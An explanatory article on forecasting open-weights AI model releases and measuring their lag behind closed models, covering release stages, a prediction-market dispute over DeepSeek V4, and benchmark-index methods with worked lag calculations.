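# Forecasting open-weights AI releases and how far they trail closed models

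## What an open-weights release is and what counts as one

An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders can use it only through the developer's product or through an API, a paid interface that lets other software send the model requests. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. The best open-weights models trail the best closed ones, and many people now try to predict when the next strong open-weights model will arrive and how close it will come to the best closed models. To do that, they need a way to measure the gap and an agreed definition of what counts as a release. That definition is hard to agree on. In April 2026, traders with money at stake disputed whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its model V4, even though anyone could download it that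 day.

### Weights, parameters and licences

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Its simplest building block takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The multipliers w are the weights and b is an added constant. Both are parameters, though people usually use "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. The developer sets their values by training the model, which means running it over an enormous amount of text and slightly adjusting each number to improve its predictions. The developer ends up with a long list of numbers and a comparatively short program that combines them. Publishing the weights means putting the list where others can download it, usually on Hugging Face, a website that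 hosts model files.

The list can be very long. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the software developer Simon Willison gives its download size as 865 gigabytes in *DeepSeek V4* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter, because DeepSeek stores most of them in a four-bit format, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one fragment of text, a design called a mixture of experts. This saves computation but not space, since the whole list must still be available. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger still at 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on groups of 64 or more AI chips in *Kimi K3* (2026). Few people own the machines to run such a model, although anyone is allowed to.

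Users who have the weights also control which version of the model they run, while API customers do not. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that on 31 July 2026 the company put a retrained model behind the API name "deepseek-v4-flash", so customers who changed nothing in their software got the new model. Two weeks later it did the same with V4-Pro and announced new prices. A company that had downloaded the April weights could keep running the April model at its own cost, or train it further on its own data.

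Open weights are not the same as open source, although developers often use the terms interchangeably. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, distinguished the two by whether the training data and code are also released. People can run and adapt a model with the weights alone, but they need the data and code as well to reproduce it or study how it was made. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. Fully open models exist, mostly from research groups such as Ai2, but forecasters of the frontier don't usually have them in mind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

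Open-weights releases also differ in their licences. DeepSeek published V4 under the standard MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the notice. Moonshot wrote its own terms for K3, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, compared them with the licence of the earlier Kimi K2. The K2 licence only required large commercial users to display the model's name. Under the K3 terms, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, including its affiliates, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. K3 is still an open-weights model, because anyone can download the files and the condition applies to only a small class of businesses. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weight" rather than "open source".

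### Who publishes weights

The list of leading publishers has changed almost completely since early 2024. In the timeline of key open-weights models in Lambert's lecture, every entry from February 2023 to April 2024 comes from Meta (the Llama series) or the French company Mistral. DeepSeek V2 follows in May 2024 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in July. Of the eleven entries after that, ten are Chinese: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K3, and four GLM models from Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The other is OpenAI's gpt-oss, published in August 2025.

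A timeline like this reflects one person's judgement of what was important (it leaves out DeepSeek V4, for instance), but usage figures suggest the same conclusion. Mozilla looked at the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Eight were open-weights models, seven of them built by Chinese developers. Most people who use closed models don't use OpenRouter, so the figures reflect the choices of developers who try different models more than the market as a whole.

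American companies still release open weights. Google publishes the Gemma models, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron family, and Amazon has released weights of its own. Meta has added Muse Spark Open, with a revenue condition much like Moonshot's. The next strong release may therefore come from any of about ten companies, which differ in their release habits and licences.

### Who forecasts releases, and what they forecast

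Much of the demand comes from people who build products. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief Raffi Krikorian said that cheaper models for routine work cost up to 50 times less than frontier AI. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and his figure is a maximum, but even a much smaller saving would affect whether a company signs a year's contract for a closed model or waits two months. Hardware buyers have more at stake because they commit to a size before seeing the model. A server sized for V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models at 160 gigabytes to download, will not hold K3.

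Releasing the weights also affects capacity, because other companies can then host the model. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. After the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter on 27 July. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so waiting for the weights would have done little to lower a customer's price that day.

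Security teams have a different reason to forecast open-weights releases. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block accounts or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, and anyone who has them can train the safeguards away. If defenders expect a downloadable model to have a certain hacking ability by spring, they have until spring to prepare. Policymakers also need forecasts, though on a longer timescale, because the case for or against banning open weights depends partly on what people will soon be able to download anyway. Mozilla noted in September 2026 that Washington had just debated such a ban and decided against it.

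These groups need two separate forecasts. A release forecast predicts when a company will next publish weights. It depends on that company's schedule, the intervals between its past releases and its willingness to publish at all. A catch-up forecast predicts when any company's open-weights model will reach the level of a particular closed one. It depends on how fast the whole field moves and on the test that defines the level. For example, someone who predicted in mid-July that Moonshot would publish K3's weights by the end of the month was right, but could still not know from that when open weights would match Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. A hardware buyer mostly needs the release forecast, while a security team usually cares more about the catch-up date. Both forecasts need to specify what counts as the release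 date, because a release has several possible dates.

### The stages of a release

A developer announces a model, opens paid access, uploads the weights and sets the licence. It may first release a version labelled a preview, then replace it with a final version weeks or months later. The whole process can take anywhere from a day to a few months.

Moonshot spread the release of K3 over eleven days. On 16 July 2026 it launched the model in its apps and API and promised the full weights "by July 27, 2026". On launch day, Tiny Core Studios (2026) found no K3 repository, documentation page or confirmed licence in Moonshot's accounts on GitHub and Hugging Face. People could use K3 but could not inspect it or run it themselves. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter, assumed that Moonshot would keep its promise and warned that many of the conclusions would be weaker if the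 weights never came. A placeholder page with a countdown clock later went up on Hugging Face. With a little under two days left, that page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed 230 people waiting for a notification.

Sources differ by a day on when the 1.56 terabytes of weights were released. Willison's entry is dated 27 July, while the newsletter Roo (2026) puts the release on 26 July. Sources also differ by a day on the launch, which Scientific American puts on 17 July and SemiAnalysis, which checked Moonshot's own posts, puts on 16 July. Time zones could account for both differences. A day doesn't matter when measuring a gap of several months. But because the weights came after the launch, any question with a deadline between 17 and 25 July would have resolved "yes" if it asked about access and "no" if it asked about weights.

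With V4, the delay came between the preview and the final version. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) announced a "Preview Release", published a technical report, and opened the chat service, the API and the downloads together. Hugging Face listed four sets of weights that day, covering the Pro and Flash models in both raw and instruction-trained form. According to DeepSeek's log, the official Flash model entered public beta on the API on 31 July, and V4-Pro reached general release on 13 August, 111 days after the preview. For the Flash update, DeepSeek redid the last phase of training and reported results far above those of the larger V4-Pro preview.

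| Stage | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 April 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
| Paid access | 24 April | 16 July |
| Weights uploaded | 24 April, as a preview | 26 or 27 July |
| Licence | MIT, 24 April | Moonshot's own terms, by 27 July |
| Final version | 13 August, in the app, website and API | No preview label |

Anyone tracking these models has to classify some of them before their release is complete. Mozilla's chart of the ten highest-scoring models on 1 September 2026 uses the category "Weights promised, not shipped", alongside "Open weights" and "Closed". A separate chart of usage includes "Licence unconfirmed". It is right to keep promised weights separate, because counting them as open dates each release too early and, if the developer changes its mind, records a release that never happened.

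### The dispute over DeepSeek V4

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people trade shares that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Each market has a written resolution rule that determines which way it pays. Polymarket leaves contested rulings to UMA, an outside system. Someone proposes an outcome and backs it with a deposit, others may challenge it, and holders of UMA's token vote if the challenges continue.

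Traders had been betting on V4 for months. In one early set of markets, which Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?* lists with $1.3 million in trades, they bet on whether "the next DeepSeek V model" would be available to the general public by a deadline such as 31 March. The rules excluded in-between versions such as V3.5 and closed tests, but did not mention previews. In a later set, traders bet on single dates. The rules for that set were much longer, and Struct, a site that records such trades, reproduces them in full. They excluded smaller spin-offs, specialised models and "experimental or preview releases (e.g., 'V4-Exp,' 'V4-Preview')" that DeepSeek had not positioned as its new flagship.

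Then DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V4 Preview. The crypto news site Coinlive reported that the market on 24 April had gone through three rounds of dispute by the end of the day.

The case for "No" was simply that the rules gave "V4-Preview" as an example of what would not qualify, and DeepSeek had used almost exactly that name. Supporters of "Yes" pointed out that the example came with a condition about the flagship, which would be redundant if every preview failed automatically. They concluded that a preview that was the flagship had to count. The press had treated the release as a flagship, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) described "preview versions of a new flagship". DeepSeek's own log headed that day's entry "DeepSeek-V4". The rules also accepted an open beta as public access, which suggests that a release did not have to be a finished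 product. On the text alone, "Yes" looks like the better reading, though anyone who read only as far as the examples had a fair complaint.

The trading record suggests a settlement of "Yes". In one of the single-date markets, with 76 traders and about $38,000 in volume, the last recorded trades priced "Yes" at 99.9 cents. In the market for 11 May, which had identical rules, Struct shows the last trades at 99.9 cents for "No". These prices are not the ruling itself, but they are hard to explain any other way. Both markets had an end date of 15 May, and DeepSeek did not announce the general release until August, so no market in the series could have paid "Yes" unless the preview counted. If "No" had prevailed, one word would have moved V4's release date under these rules from April to August at the earliest.

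A second difficulty, which got less attention, was that the rules went by US Eastern time. Liu (2026), in *China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release*, put the announcement at around noon in China, which is around midnight in New York. A few minutes could therefore determine whether the release fell on 23 or 24 April, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* gives 23 April as the day the models became available.

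The market's rules did not require weights, so a V4 available only through DeepSeek's website and API would also have satisfied them. DeepSeek uploaded the weights the same day, so the distinction cost nobody money, but anyone who read the market's price as the chance of downloadable weights misread it. Under the same wording, a market on K3 would have paid out on 16 July, when the weights were still ten or eleven days away.

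Looser wording also leads to disputes. The play-money market *When will Deepseek V4 be released?* on Manifold counted whatever model succeeded V3, "probably" the one behind DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" API name. In August 2025 traders were arguing over whether V3.1 met that test. The API name could do little to settle the question, because DeepSeek's log shows that the company changed the model behind it five times between V3 and V4. Questions outside AI have the same problem. In June 2026 a $345 million Polymarket bet on peace with Iran stalled over the word "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

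### A checklist for release questions

- Define the event as an upload. "Anyone can download the full weights from the developer's own website or Hugging Face account" is something a stranger can check. If paid access is enough, write that instead, and do not call the result a forecast of open weights.
- Decide beforehand whether a preview counts, and allow no exception that depends on how the developer "positions" the model.
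- Say which models qualify. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, the smallest member of a new family, and a question about "the next DeepSeek model" would have had to take a view on it.
- Give an hour and a time zone for the deadline, and take the time from the upload record, not from news reports.
- State whether the licence matters. K3 passes a test of "anyone can download it" and fails one of "any company may sell access to it".
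- Name the page that decides the question and a fallback in case it changes. "A consensus of credible reporting" would not have settled V4, since Bloomberg's reporters put "preview" and "flagship" in the same sentence.
- For a catch-up question, add the test, its version, the score to reach and who has to have run it.
- Try the draft on V4 and K3. If two people using it come up with different dates for either release, rewrite it.

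## Measuring the lag between open and closed models

A question about when open models will catch up with closed ones has to name a test, and the choice of test can change the answer a great deal. DeepSeek's V3, published in December 2024, trailed closed models by about three and a half months on one widely used index and by almost ten months on another. Both figures come from plotting the best closed score and the best open-weights score over time and measuring the distance between the two lines.

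### Two frontiers and two distances

The procedure starts with an index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Using one benchmark would be simpler, but its results can't show which model is ahead once all the leading models score close to 100%.

The next step is to draw the frontiers. For any day t, let F_closed(t) be the highest score that any closed model had reached by that day, and let F_open(t) be the same for open-weights models. Each line looks like a staircase, flat until someone releases a better model and then vertical. The vertical distance between the two staircases is the score gap:

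score gap on day t = F_closed(t) − F_open(t)

The horizontal distance is the lag. Let T(s) be the first day on which a closed model scored s or higher. For an open-weights model with score s whose developer published the weights on day d,

lag at release = d − T(s)

On any day t, the same calculation for the best open-weights model so far gives

standing lag on day t = t − T(F_open(t))

The score gap is measured in index points and the lag in days or months. A buyer who wants to know how much better the closed model is today needs the score gap, while someone planning around a date needs the lag.

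### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Very few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would compare models that sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. They assume that

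score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units below it should score 12%. A larger slope means that scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a narrower range of capability.

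Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one link the models tested on only one. To keep those links strong, the researchers dropped any model with three or fewer results, and Epoch AI still requires at least four to give a model an ECI.

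The fit does not determine the scale's unit or zero point. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predictions, and so would adding a constant to all the capabilities and difficulties. Epoch therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set success rate. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this time horizon. By that conversion, a gap of 8 points between the best closed and open models means that the closed model can handle tasks about three times as long.

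Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number simplifies capability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Similarly, an open-weights model built for mathematics can excel at it and still get a modest ECI. An index for one field is more useful to someone who cares about that field, and Epoch publishes separate versions of the ECI for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

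### How the Artificial Analysis index works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of test scores. It sets the weights itself, while Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the data. Artificial Analysis also runs every model under the same conditions, whereas Epoch combines its own test runs with results from developers and outside leaderboards.

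Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis' intelligence index, in use since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The categories are knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, and each counts for 25%. One of the heaviest evaluations, at 15%, is AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects with thousands of source files. Its result is an Elo rating, a number derived largely from head-to-head comparisons between models, which the company converts to a score with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. A model rated 1000 therefore gets 25 out of 100, which adds 3.75 points to its index. The company also has indices for single professions, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases their weights on how often each capability appears in that profession's work.

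The score gap on this index can change a lot in a day. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 on 16 June, Claude Fable 5 led with 60, and two open-weights models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax M3, were tied at 44. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same day, and its score of 51 cut the gap from 16 points to 9. However, Anthropic's customers could not use Fable 5 at the time, and the best closed model available to them was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56. The gap was therefore 5 points if only available models count. The frontier is usually defined as the best score reached so far, which includes Fable 5.

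### DeepSeek-V3 on the ECI

The table in Epoch AI's October 2025 study has everything needed to compute one lag by hand. DeepSeek-V3 appears there with a release date of 26 December 2024 and a score of 132.34, higher than any earlier open-weights model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held the closed frontier at 130.00 since 20 June. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. The first scored 134.62, and the second scored 135.31 or 136.75 depending on the reasoning setting. No closed model had reached 132.34 before that day, so T(132.34) is 12 September, and

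lag at release = 26 December − 12 September = 105 days

OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 140.56, nine days before V3. The score gap on 26 December was therefore 140.56 − 132.34, or 8.22 points.

Even in the right table, the dates are easy to misread. Epoch lists one date for each version of a model and another for the model's first publication. Anthropic updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the update scored 133.55, but the publication column still shows 20 June. Anyone who sorts by that column will match V3 to the October update but date the update to June, and get a lag of about six months.

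After the release, the standing lag grows by one day every day because T(132.34) is fixed. It was 106 days on 27 December, 111 on New Year's Day and 129 on 19 January. On 20 January DeepSeek published R1, which scores 139.86 in the May 2026 edition of Epoch's table. No closed model had reached that level before o1 on 17 December, so the standing lag fell to 34 days and then began growing again. The May 2026 edition still dates V3's match to 12 September.

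The measured lag thus depends on the day it is calculated, which writers often leave out. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, defines the lag by taking the best open-weights score and looking back to when the closed frontier was at that level. He also describes the result as the time open models took to catch up, but the two are the same only on the day the open model is released. By 19 January, V3's standing lag included the 24 days since it had caught up.

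### Other indices, other answers

The developer yaroslavvb runs a public tracker that applies the same formula to version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index. It includes only the 23 of 324 open-weights models that beat every earlier one (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). V3 has the widest gap, at 9.8 months. The first closed model to match its score was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. SemiAnalysis used a third measure, an equal-weight average of four benchmarks with the best result of each era set to 100. V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 95.5, which SemiAnalysis counted as a match.

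| Measure | Closed model matched to DeepSeek-V3 | Release of the closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 3.4 months |
| Four-benchmark average (SemiAnalysis) | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 7.5 months |
| Intelligence Index v4.1 (yaroslavvb) | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 9.8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the tests cover. Half the weight of version 4.1 goes to three tests of agents on multi-step tasks, which cover office work, jobs on a computer's command line, and customer service for a bank. Models from 2024 mostly predate this kind of work. They all score close to zero on tests far above their level, so chance decides their order. yaroslavvb warns that 2023 models score low on this index and that their order is noisy. He removed Solar Mini because the index placed it above open-weights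 models that were clearly stronger when it came out.

The ECI includes older, easier benchmarks on which the models of 2024 scored differently. In Epoch's table, V3 is more than five points above Claude 3 Opus, a difference that would hardly show up on a test both models mostly fail. The ECI figure is therefore probably the better one for V3, although it may be somewhat too favorable, because Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open-weights models tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. The argument against the Artificial Analysis index is much weaker for models from 2026, which can do much of the agent work.

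The rest comes from the staircase shape, which can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in time. In the October table, Claude 3 Opus has 126.79 points, GPT-4o 128.42 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130.00. Anthropic and OpenAI released the three within four months, and only 3.2 points separate them. If V3 had scored 2.34 points less, it would have been matched with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lag would have been 189 days instead of 105. An error of that size is quite possible, since Epoch's May 2026 table gives V3 an uncertainty range from 130.21 to 137.90.

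A small difference in score can change the measured lag more when one closed model holds the lead for a long time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. An open-weights model that scored just below GPT-4 would match a closed model from March 2023, while one that scored just above it would match a model from about a year later.

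### When a near miss counts as catching up

Because the scores are uncertain, anyone measuring the lag must decide whether an open-weights model that scores slightly below a closed one has caught up. In a study covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI used a test of statistical significance to decide. For each day, it took the best open-weights model so far and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. The gap for that day is the time since that date, and the headline figure is the average of the daily gaps.

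Epoch tested for "significantly better" with a bootstrap. It draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, so that some results appear twice and others not at all, and then re-estimates every model's ECI. It repeats this many times. Each repetition compares the two models on the same redrawn data, so a change that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison. Epoch counts the open-weights model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repetitions.

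This rule is generous because an open-weights model that loses 94 repetitions out of 100 still counts as a match. The average gap was four months under this rule, and six months when Epoch required the open-weights model to score higher than the closed one.

The scores in the study's table show how the two-month difference can arise. On 28 May the best open-weights model with an ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.60. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model above that level, on 18 November 2025, so the strict rule gives a standing lag of 191 days. But the closed frontier rose slowly that winter, and its leader until 5 February was GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.19. If K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the repetitions but never beat a later leader, the count would start on 4 February, the last day of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead, and the lag would be 113 days.

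Epoch's rule also shortens the measured lag by counting from the end of the matched model's lead, whereas T(s) is the day a closed model first reached the score. The two dates are a day apart for an open score that falls between two steps of the staircase, but they would be about a year apart for a model that tied with GPT-4.

Measuring the score gap requires no such rule, since release dates are known exactly. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It also provides a rough check on the lag. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability grew by 0.55 of their units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 on their scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of 20 points on the ECI, so their estimate equals roughly 13 ECI points a year. At that pace, the frontier takes a little over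 seven months to rise 8 points, or between six and nine months across the 95% interval for growth.

That result favours the six-month figure. The four-month figure is valid for a narrower question, which is how recent a closed leader has to be for the data to show that it is better. The strict rule is the better choice for finding when open-weights models became as good as a closed one in the ordinary sense. Both figures cover only models that people can use and that have enough public results, so any stronger models that closed companies have not released would add to the gap.

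Epoch called the four-month lag slightly larger than the three-month average from its October 2025 study. But the October researchers averaged over score levels and the May researchers averaged over days, so the one-month difference is weak evidence that the lag grew.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All the lags so far are backward-looking. Each starts from an existing open-weights model and measures how much earlier a closed model reached its score. Forecasting catch-up requires the forward-looking lag, which runs from a closed model to the first open-weights model that reaches its score.

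The two measures give different lags even over the same few months. V3 scored higher than every earlier closed model but lower than o1-preview, which was released on 12 September 2024, so the backward-looking lag from V3 is 105 days. The first open-weights model to beat o1-preview was R1, on 20 January 2025, so the forward-looking lag from o1-preview is 130 days. On a chart, the backward-looking lag is plotted in December, when V3 was released, and the forward-looking lag in September, when o1-preview was released.

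Forward-looking lags have a problem at the recent end, because many of them are not over yet. In the May 2026 table, the first open-weights model to pass GPT-5's score of 150.00 was Kimi K2.6, after 256 days. (GLM-5.1 had missed it by 0.06 points two weeks earlier.) For later closed leaders the wait was still going on when the study period ended on 28 May:

| Closed model | Release | Days until an open-weights match |
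|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 256 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | more than 191 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | more than 168 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | more than 35 |

Averaging only the finished waits leaves out the long ones. A closed model that is 100 days old can contribute a finished wait only if an open model matched it in less than 100 days, so the latest part of the chart will always seem to show open models catching up faster. Treating the unfinished waits as if they ended today also understates the lag, since it would record 35 days for GPT-5.5 Pro when the entry should be "more than 35 days".

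The backward-looking lag avoids this because every case is complete by the time it enters the data, so an analyst can fairly compare this month's figure with last year's. But it covers only gaps that an open-weights model has already closed. If a closed-model developer made an unusually large advance last month, the backward-looking lag will not reflect it until an open-weights model matches it.

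### Keep to one edition of an index

Both indices change over time, and so do the scores of unchanged models. Epoch estimates all its scores together, so a new benchmark or new results can change older models' scores. Between the October 2025 and May 2026 tables, V3's score rose from 132.34 to 133.13, but its lag at release stayed at 105 days because its first closed match was the same. The score of Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, rose from 134.84 to 140.60. Its first closed match changed from o1-mini to o1, so its lag fell from 303 days to 207.

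Mixing the two tables gives a third answer. Kimi K2's score in the May edition is just above o1's 140.56 points in the October edition. An analyst who looked up the newer score in the older table would therefore pass over o1, compare Kimi K2 with a closed model from spring 2025, and conclude that Kimi K2 trailed by less than four months.

Artificial Analysis makes larger changes. When it went from version 3 to version 4.0 in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported, because the company had replaced three older tests with harder ones. An open-weights model that scored 60 on version 3 would therefore seem to be ahead of every closed model on version 4.0. By the end of November, the company had used nine versions in 2026, and all ten components of version 4.1 had been changed or removed by version 5.0.1. Even the August update, which Artificial Analysis (2026)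 called minor, raised scores slightly, and a slight rise can change a lag by months when a score is near the edge of a step.

A new index version also shortens the history of comparable scores. To calculate T(s), an analyst needs scores for old closed models on the same version as the new open-weights ones, and retesting old models takes time and money. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language model designs, updated its index scores at the start of November. Of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis, 15 had a score on version 5.0. Raschka kept the version 4.3.2 scores in a separate field with their own date and left missing scores blank. Anyone who publishes a lag should do the same, and should recalculate both frontiers whenever the version changes.

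## How the lag changed in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, the strongest open-weights models arrived between one and ten months after the first closed model that performed as well, and none overtook the best closed model. People still disagree about whether the lag was shrinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked in December 2024 and then fell. On the ECI, it was only about a month in January 2025 and then grew for most of the year.

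### Ten releases on one index

The May 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table has scores for ten commonly cited open-weights releases from this period. For each release, the table below lists the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

| Open-weights model | Weights published | ECI | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33 days |
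| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 133.13 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 105 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.86 | o1 | 34 days |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 133.13 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 205 days |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 139.73 | o1 | 133 days |
| Kimi K2 | 12 July 2025 | 140.60 | o1 | 207 days |
| Qwen3-235B, July update | 25 July 2025 | 145.81 | o3 and o4-mini | 100 days |
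| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.79 | o1 | 231 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.60 | o3 and o4-mini | 204 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | o3 and o4-mini | 229 days |

Llama 3.1 405B came closer to the leading closed model of its day than any other model in the list. It scored 0.95 points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI's October 2025 study rated the two as level. This near-tie lasted 51 days, until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and Llama fell more than seven points behind.

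DeepSeek-V3 reached the level of those two models at the end of December, but by then OpenAI had released the full o1, which scored 9.7 points higher. The lead looked just as large on individual tests. Epoch AI found that o1 beat the best downloadable model of the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics test.

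Twenty-five days after V3, DeepSeek published R1 and cut the gap to o1 from 9.7 points to 3.0. R1 came 34 days after OpenAI gave developers access to o1 on 17 December, and only 46 days after 5 December, which Epoch lists as the date OpenAI first published the model.

The next release, Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025, was a disappointment. The larger of its two downloadable versions, Maverick, scored the same as V3 and 6.7 points below R1, which was already eleven weeks old. TIME had written in November 2024 that an open Llama 4 could shrink the gap further.

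Three of the next four releases in the table, the first Qwen3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b, scored within a point of R1 and matched the same closed model, o1. Their lags grew from 133 to 231 days only because each came out later than the last. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, which scored 9.2 points higher. The exception, Alibaba's July update of Qwen3, was only 1.6 points behind the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4, until GPT-5 came out 13 days later.

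Open-weights models gained little in the rest of 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking scored slightly lower than the July Qwen3, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.65 points higher. Over the same months the top closed-model score rose by more than six points, first with GPT-5 and then with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November. By the end of the year DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.7 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro.

V3.2's lag of 229 days is uncertain because a score one point higher would have cut it to 116 days. V3.2 would then have passed o3 and Grok 4, and its first closed match would have been GPT-5. Epoch's uncertainty range for V3.2's score is 143.27 to 152.46, so an error of one point is possible. Still, K2 Thinking, a month earlier, had a similar lag to V3.2's 229 days, and the next two open leaders, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K2.6 in April, had lags of 173 and 153 days. Five or six months is therefore a safer estimate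 for the turn of 2026 than seven and a half, though it is still much longer than R1's lag.

### One year behind, or three and a half months?

The two best-known estimates for these years both come from Epoch AI, and they differ widely. In November 2024, a study led by Ben Cottier found that the best open model was on a par with closed models from about a year before. According to TIME, the study compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. The lag varied between benchmarks, and Epoch AI later gave the range as 5 to 22 months.

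In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average score gap was 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14), about the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

Most of the eight-month fall in the lag over a single year has causes other than open models catching up, and Llama 3.1 405B shows the largest of them. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, 497 days (16 months) after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On the ECI, too, it appears to be the first open-weights model to score higher than GPT-4 (Alibaba's Qwen2-72B had missed by a quarter of a point in June). On the same index, Llama 3.1 405B was therefore 16 months behind when measured against GPT-4 and 33 days behind when measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

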